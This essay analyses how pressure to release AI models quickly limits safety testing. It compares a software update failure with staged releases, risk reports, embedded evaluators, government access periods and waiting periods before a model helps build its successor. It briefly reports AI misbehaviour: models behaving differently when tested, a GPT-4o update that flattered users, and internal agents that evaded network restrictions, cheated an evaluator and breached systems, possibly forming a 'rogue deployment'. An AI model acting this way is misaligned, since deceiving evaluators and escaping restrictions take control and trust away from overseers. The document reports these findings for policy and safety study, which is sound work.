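- A separate program, the validator, checked each new data file before release, but it wrongly assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values.
- Four releases of such files in March and April caused no trouble, because they also accepted anything in the 21st field.

The 19 July file was the first to require a particular value for the 21st item. Falcon looked for that item in a list of 20, read memory it should not have, and crashed Windows.

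CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). This protected computers that had not yet received the file but did not fix those that had crashed. Customers and CrowdStrike's staff had to repair those by hand until the company introduced automated methods on 22 July. About 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

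To prevent the crashes, the testers needed one more test case, with a particular value in the last field, rather than more time with the same tests. That case might have taken minutes to run. Even without it, a gradual rollout would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited an hour or two, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Nothing in CrowdStrike's account suggests that impatient customers hurried this file.

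Some of the changes CrowdStrike then made prevent this fault or similar ones. Its tools now check that the number of fields matches the number of values, Falcon checks the length of the list before reading from it, and automated tests try a particular value in every field. CrowdStrike also tests every new data file, not just the first of each type.

Other changes limit the harm from unforeseen faults. CrowdStrike now sends data files to successively larger groups of computers, and staff study the results from one group before moving to the next. Customers can decide where and when to install the files. The company also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code.

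### Which conditions for fast releases AI models meet

Fast software releases are safest when each change is small, automated tests can catch old faults that return, updates reach users gradually, and the maker can quickly undo them. The software studies don't measure how much each condition contributes. AI models meet these conditions fairly well for everyday faults that many users notice, but poorly for rare and serious misuse.

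Small code changes are easier to test because engineers can see which lines are new and concentrate their tests there. Training a model further usually alters numbers throughout it, and engineers have no list of which behaviours will change. OpenAI, for example, had expected only subtle changes from the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. A company can make narrower changes by adding a classifier or editing a model's standing instructions, since these are separate from the model and easy to reverse. But even a short instruction can affect every answer, so testers can't safely assume that a small edit has a small effect.

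Automated regression tests check that things that used to work still do, but someone first has to write down the right result. In one Firefox test, the tester visits two websites, clicks Back twice and then Forward twice, and checks that the pages appear in the expected order. An AI company can do something similar with known jailbreaks, as OpenAI did when it reran old attacks on Astra. But many requests to a model have no single right answer, and the model may answer the same request differently each time. To test for flattery, for example, someone has to decide how much praise is too much.

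Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, which ordinary browser features don't do. Ordinary software can have faults outside its tests too, as the CrowdStrike failure shows, so the difference between models and other software is partly one of degree. A browser has a long list of features, but people can ask a model for almost anything, and no list of tests comes close to covering that.

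Gradual rollout works when a small group of early users is likely to run into the fault. The formula for missing a fault in repeated test runs, with users in place of runs, also shows how likely it is that at least one of them does:

| Users who would trigger the fault | Chance among the first 10,000 users | Chance among the first 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
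| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% |

CrowdStrike's fault would have shown up in almost any group of users. But if only one user in a million would try to make a biological weapon with a new model, the first 10,000 users would almost certainly not include such a person. A service with hundreds of millions of users would have hundreds of them, and a few could do most of the harm.

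When an AI company releases a model to a small group first, it might not find out even if someone in that group misuses it. Firefox sends a report when it crashes, and the owner of a broken computer complains. Someone who gets dangerous help from a model has good reason to keep quiet, so the company has to detect the misuse through its own monitoring. Staged release can still reduce harm, because the company can choose early users it trusts. But if those users would never misuse the model, the company learns little from them about what others will do with it.

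A company can quickly roll back a model that it runs on its own or rented computers. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. A hosted model is easier to repair than CrowdStrike's software because the company can replace it without touching customers' computers. But the old version has to be safe, and restoring it doesn't undo harm that has already happened. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but it took ten days to get nearly all the computers running again. The theft of a database or the copying of a recipe for a pathogen might be impossible to undo.

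A developer cannot roll back a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make it work), and those people can ignore any corrected version. Almost a fifth of Firefox users did not update, even though an old version offered little advantage and left known security holes open. People who want a model for harmful purposes have a much stronger reason to keep the version with weaker safeguards. Testing meant to keep them from getting a dangerous ability therefore has to finish before the developer publishes the weights.

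## Staged release, continuous evaluation and fixed waiting periods

When a company finishes testing a model before releasing it, every customer has to wait. The company can make testing time depend less on user demand by releasing the model to a few customers first, testing on a schedule independent of launches, or accepting a fixed waiting period. But it still risks losing impatient users unless its rivals have to wait too, and no arrangement now in use ensures that.

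### Staged release from GPT-2 to Claude Fable

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few users and widens access as it gathers evidence. The first users get what they want and testing continues, but everyone else knows a better model exists.

OpenAI used a staged release in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model. It feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Outside researchers studied the risks in the meantime, and OpenAI summarised the results in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019). People rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the next-largest version. A detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

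OpenAI then published the full model as planned, having found reasons during the staged release to go ahead but none to change the model. The staged release shows little about the effect of impatient customers, because GPT-2 had no paying customers, but it does show how a rival can end a staged release early. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own full-sized copy in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

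Anthropic faced much greater risks with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations that defend computer systems or maintain important software. Axios reported that the company then thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release. About two months later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone.

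The main change in between was a new set of classifiers that screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that outsiders competing for rewards had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

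It is less clear what Anthropic learned from the defenders' use of Mythos Preview. Their experience could not show whether the classifiers would stop criminals, and Fable 5 was a newer model than the one they had used. The first stage probably helped mainly by giving Anthropic time to build the classifiers and giving defenders a head start, the benefit that Landolt and colleagues analyze. The US government still wasn't satisfied, and Fable 5 went offline three days after launch and stayed offline until Anthropic agreed to add cybersecurity safeguards.

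Anthropic wrote that its priority was to "safely release Fable as soon as we could", even if that meant safeguards that were too broad. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the weaker model. Broad safeguards can replace some testing time because they let a company launch before it knows exactly which requests are dangerous.

Customers then have a reason to push for looser safeguards. On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with adjusted safety interventions, lower costs for some users and new privacy protections for businesses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents the launch as a possible new playbook in which companies have to address customers' concerns as well as offer a smarter model. Some of the adjustments may only have corrected mistakes, since Anthropic had always planned to reduce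 false alarms. Still, after a staged release, user demand can affect how strict the safeguards are as well as how long testing lasts.

The main objection to staged release is that users outside the first group can go to a rival that admits everyone. Anthropic partly addressed this with Fable by holding back a few dangerous abilities instead of the whole model. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8, so most customers lost almost nothing and had little reason to leave. Biologists and security researchers lost much more, but Anthropic could give some of them the less restricted version after checking who they were.

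This approach works only while the classifiers are good enough for the model they are used with. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by late November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and that some launches had been delayed.

### Testing on a timetable

Continuous evaluation runs constantly or on a schedule independent of launch dates. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, has committed it to publishing a risk report every three to six months. User demand for a new model doesn't move the report's deadline forward, but the report doesn't delay the model's release either. At its average pace in early 2026, Anthropic would release three to six flagship models between reports.

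Periodic reports also give outsiders something to review without having to finish before a product launch. In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated how much the company's research was speeding up. The same month, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research, based on what it expected of future models. The timing doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind.

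METR has also tried assessing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used them. According to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the companies had no right to approve the final text. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

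According to its *Progress Report March - June 2026*, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Testing one finished model before its public release would probably not have supported that conclusion, which also depends on the agents' access inside each company and how closely people watch them.

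This approach is slow. METR published the report in May, roughly two months after the assessment period ended. At the rate Segreto counted for early 2026, the industry would have released seven or eight more flagships in that time. An assessment of a company's practices goes out of date more slowly than an assessment of one model, but the agents the report describes may already have successors.

Monitoring after launch is faster. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests, which a filter that checks one request at a time would miss. But customers can object to monitoring too, and Mowshowitz lists the data rules as a possible reason for Anthropic's slower growth. If a company loosened its monitoring to win those customers back, it would weaken a safety check even though its evaluation window stayed the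 same.

Critics of continuous evaluation usually object that users encounter flaws before testers do, as they did with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter them. Defenders of continuous evaluation can reply that every testing period misses some flaws, and that continued testing shortens the time people are exposed to them. This is a good reply for flaws a company can repair, such as flattery, but when a flaw could cause irreversible harm, continuous evaluation can only supplement testing before launch.

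Another objection is that the company's own staff and systems use a model before the public does. In the OpenAI incident mentioned earlier, agents in internal training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of two companies' systems. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) notes that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. No public launch date was involved, and the people concerned had full access. Even continuous monitoring can therefore take two months to produce a warning that anyone acts on.

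### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff, so they can study models before the public or even most employees use them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff this access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

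Evaluators embedded in a company can start work before there is a release candidate. They can follow a model through training, build their tests in advance and learn which of the company's assurances to doubt. If executives move a launch up by two weeks, these evaluators lose less than a team that was due to receive the model in those two weeks. An embedded team could also have avoided some of the trouble METR had with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when METR was a week into its work before it learned which checkpoint was final.

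But embedded evaluators can't make the company wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the comparison with banks leaves out three things that make bank supervision work. The bank doesn't pay the supervisor directly, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and it can ultimately take action, such as freezing a product. METR takes no fees for its evaluations, which partly meets the first condition, but it can't order a company to stop.

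A public warning from evaluators with inside knowledge could still hurt a company enough to delay a launch, especially if the company is about to sell shares. The arrangements are only a few weeks old, so no company is yet known to have moved a release date because an embedded evaluator objected. Redactions like those in METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed could also weaken a warning.

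### Up to 30 days for the US government

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government also held back Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that summer. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like a licensing system.

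A government that asks every large developer for the same period could protect testing well, because no company would have to fear losing users to an American rival that had skipped the wait. But "up to 30 days" is only a maximum, so a company that offers three days of access is still within the limit, and impatient users push companies toward shorter periods. The European Union's 20-business-day standard at least describes how long an adequate evaluation usually takes.

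Outsiders also can't tell whether the government treats companies alike. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. If officials hold one company's model for a month and clear its rival's in a week, the framework gives companies another reason to worry about losing users. Officials may have good reason to keep details of a model's hacking ability secret, but they could publish how long they had each model without revealing those details.

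Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law with firmer requirements. Government agencies or organisations they license would have to test frontier models, and the government could use a defined administrative process to block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, and its competitors would have to obey the law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports both ideas but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. A fixed minimum period would need less judgment, because checking compliance would only require counting the days before release.

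### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Amodei also proposes a fixed wait, but for a company's internal use of a model. After developing a significantly more capable model, the company could not use it to improve future frontier models for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and an agency could lengthen the period. The wait is meant to keep people in control of *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI models helps build a better one.

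The company could sell the new model to the public on the first day of this wait and keep its testing before public release as short as it is now. The proposal therefore gives testers more time before a model starts influencing its successors, but it does not reduce the pressure from customers.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to improve the capabilities of future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next generation of models' pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It plans to use the time to protect the new model's weights and improve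 its alignment.

Someone has to decide when such a wait begins and which version of the model it covers. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, offers a detailed design:

- The developer sends an auditor a *hash* of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model's weights.
- For a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing.
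- The developer may keep training the model in the meantime.
- In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

The hash would prevent a company from testing one version and using another. But a repaired model has new weights and therefore a new hash. Taken literally, the rule would restart the ten-day wait for a team that fixed a flaw on the ninth day, so some developers might leave small flaws unfixed. An auditor could reduce that temptation by allowing a shorter wait after a narrow repair, but would then have to judge how narrow the repair was.

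Annawang considered making developers also stop training during the wait but decided against it. A pause in training would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They could also keep improving their training methods while they waited and make a larger jump when training resumed.

### How much a wait would slow research

Several forecasters have estimated what these waits would do to the pace of AI development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the proposal through a model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. "ASI" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, published the group's own estimates:

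| Wait before research use | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The two sets of results agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland's results are medians from very wide ranges. For the longer wait, he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption he calls generous. A rule that covered only large improvements would probably cause less delay.

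Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Suppose the old model lets a company do research 1.6 times as fast as it could without AI, and the new one lets it work twice as fast as it could without AI. During a 60-day wait, the company does 80% of the research it could have done with the new model, so it loses the equivalent of 12 days. Over ten such waits, it loses about 120 days.

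People who want to slow AI development find these numbers disappointing. Amodei wrote in his first essay on pacing that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He considers a case in which only six generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. The six waits would then total 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one. Lifland thinks 14 days would have a small but real effect and give Anthropic useful practice.

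For testers, though, the small delay is worthwhile. In the illustration above, they get 60 days with each model before it joins the research, while the company loses only 12 days of progress. Anthropic might still give up the practice if it lost 12 days to a rival each time, but no company would fall behind because of the rule if every company followed it.

Amodei calls the six-week postponement of pretraining "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates from his modelling that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate, since Anthropic's other research continues. Both may be right, because six weeks can erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

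### Starting the clock at public release

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that companies be required to wait until the public has had access to a model for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. He argues that if a company doesn't trust a model with the public, it should trust it even less with designing the next model. A monitor that can't catch a model helping a customer make a bioweapon is unlikely to catch a group of agents tampering with their successor's training data.

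Patel also worries that companies will stop releasing their best models. Preparing a model for the public takes filters, interfaces, legal work and extra training, all of which slow down research. The reward may also be shrinking. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites an investment fund's leaked letter. According to the letter, about a third of all Claude use is now Anthropic's own, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. This estimate deserves some caution, but if it is roughly right, paying users may gradually lose their influence over how quickly companies develop models, whether or not those users grow more patient.

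Anthropic's staff already get better models than its customers. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, Brinton used a METR chart to compare the models available to most Anthropic employees with those available to the public from late February to late September 2026. The internal models averaged about five points higher on an index of ability. Brinton would limit companies to publicly released models for their research, with no extra waiting period.

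Patel's rule has a serious drawback for safety testing. Under Amodei's version, a company can test a model for release during the wait, so 30 days of testing need not delay research use at all. Under Patel's version, the same 30 days come before the 90-day clock starts, so the company has to wait 120 days to use the model for research. Each extra day of testing before launch delays that research by a day. Companies that already want to launch early to please users would have another strong reason to do so.

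Patel says companies should take the time to make their models honest and to build safeguards against misuse. But a company racing its rivals might not take that time voluntarily, so the rule would also need a minimum testing period before public release.

AdamYedidia finds most of Patel's argument convincing but doubts that 90 days of public use without incident would prove much about a model's safety for research. There is good reason for this doubt, because Patel also suggests that released models might refuse advanced machine-learning research so that foreign rivals can't use them for it. The public would then never see the model do the research that the waiting period is meant to make safer.

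### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies begin by publishing two numbers for each generation of models. *Time to build* is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. *Time to check* is the time an independent team with full access needs to complete a review whose scope it set in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

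Rosenbacke and colleagues are less concerned about how long checking takes than about what they call *review debt*, which builds up when a company trains or deploys a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last. Checking can take as long as building or longer, and a long check isn't necessarily a good one. Suppose a company finishes a new generation every 30 days, but its only review team needs 45 days to check each one. After 360 days, the company has built 12 generations and the team has checked 8, leaving 4 unchecked. If AI then halves the building time but not the checking time, the backlog grows by 16 in the next 360 days.

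With the two numbers, customers could see some of the testing, which they otherwise can't judge. Rivals could also see how fast a company is moving, which makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company could publish the numbers alone without slowing down or revealing how its models work, so the proposal is unusually easy to start. But publication by itself doesn't give testers more time.

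Companies would also have reasons to manipulate the numbers. They could start the building clock late or define the review so narrowly that it always finishes quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want an independent supervisor to keep both clocks and the original records. They also want each company to state in advance which checks it must complete before the next step. At first the company would only publish this rule. An outsider would later get the power to enforce it, because a rule that binds only one company would put that company at a disadvantage.

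### When every rival faces the same users

The options differ most in what they do to a public launch and in what a company risks by adopting one alone:

| Option | Effect on the public launch | Main risk for a company acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Delays it for users outside the first group | Those users leave |
| Risk reports and embedded evaluators | None directly | Bad publicity |
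| US access framework | Sometimes delays it | A rival gets quicker clearance |
| Wait before research use | None | Slower research |
| Patel's public waiting period | Rewards an earlier launch | Slower research |
| Published building and checking times | None directly | Unflattering comparisons |
| Minimum testing period for all companies | Delays it equally | Does not arise |

The last row describes a rule that would apply before public release, which neither Amodei's wait nor the US framework provides. It is the only option listed that directly protects testing time from competition for users. If two rivals both have to test for four extra weeks, neither gains a head start. Users may still be annoyed, and both companies may earn less that month, but users have no newer model to switch to.

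A common waiting period would protect companies only from losing customers to competitors that also had to wait. Customers could still move to foreign developers or download open-weight models. Open-weight models have so far gained a much larger share of token traffic than of spending, so a common wait among the leading American companies would probably protect most of their revenue at first. That protection would weaken as models outside the rule improved, unless other countries adopted similar rules.

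Testers would also need enough staff to use the waiting period. At the release rate of early 2026, a 60-day wait for every flagship would put seven or eight models in testing at once. A rule that covered only significant advances would require far fewer testers. But it would reward companies for splitting an advance into small upgrades, as the EU code's exemption for similar models does.

Annawang's design for internal waits avoids this by comparing each new checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. A rule for public releases could do the same. Developers could release small upgrades quickly until together they added up to a substantial advance, and the next one would then have to wait. This could give users frequent releases while guaranteeing testers a period with each model substantially more capable than the last one they had fully tested.
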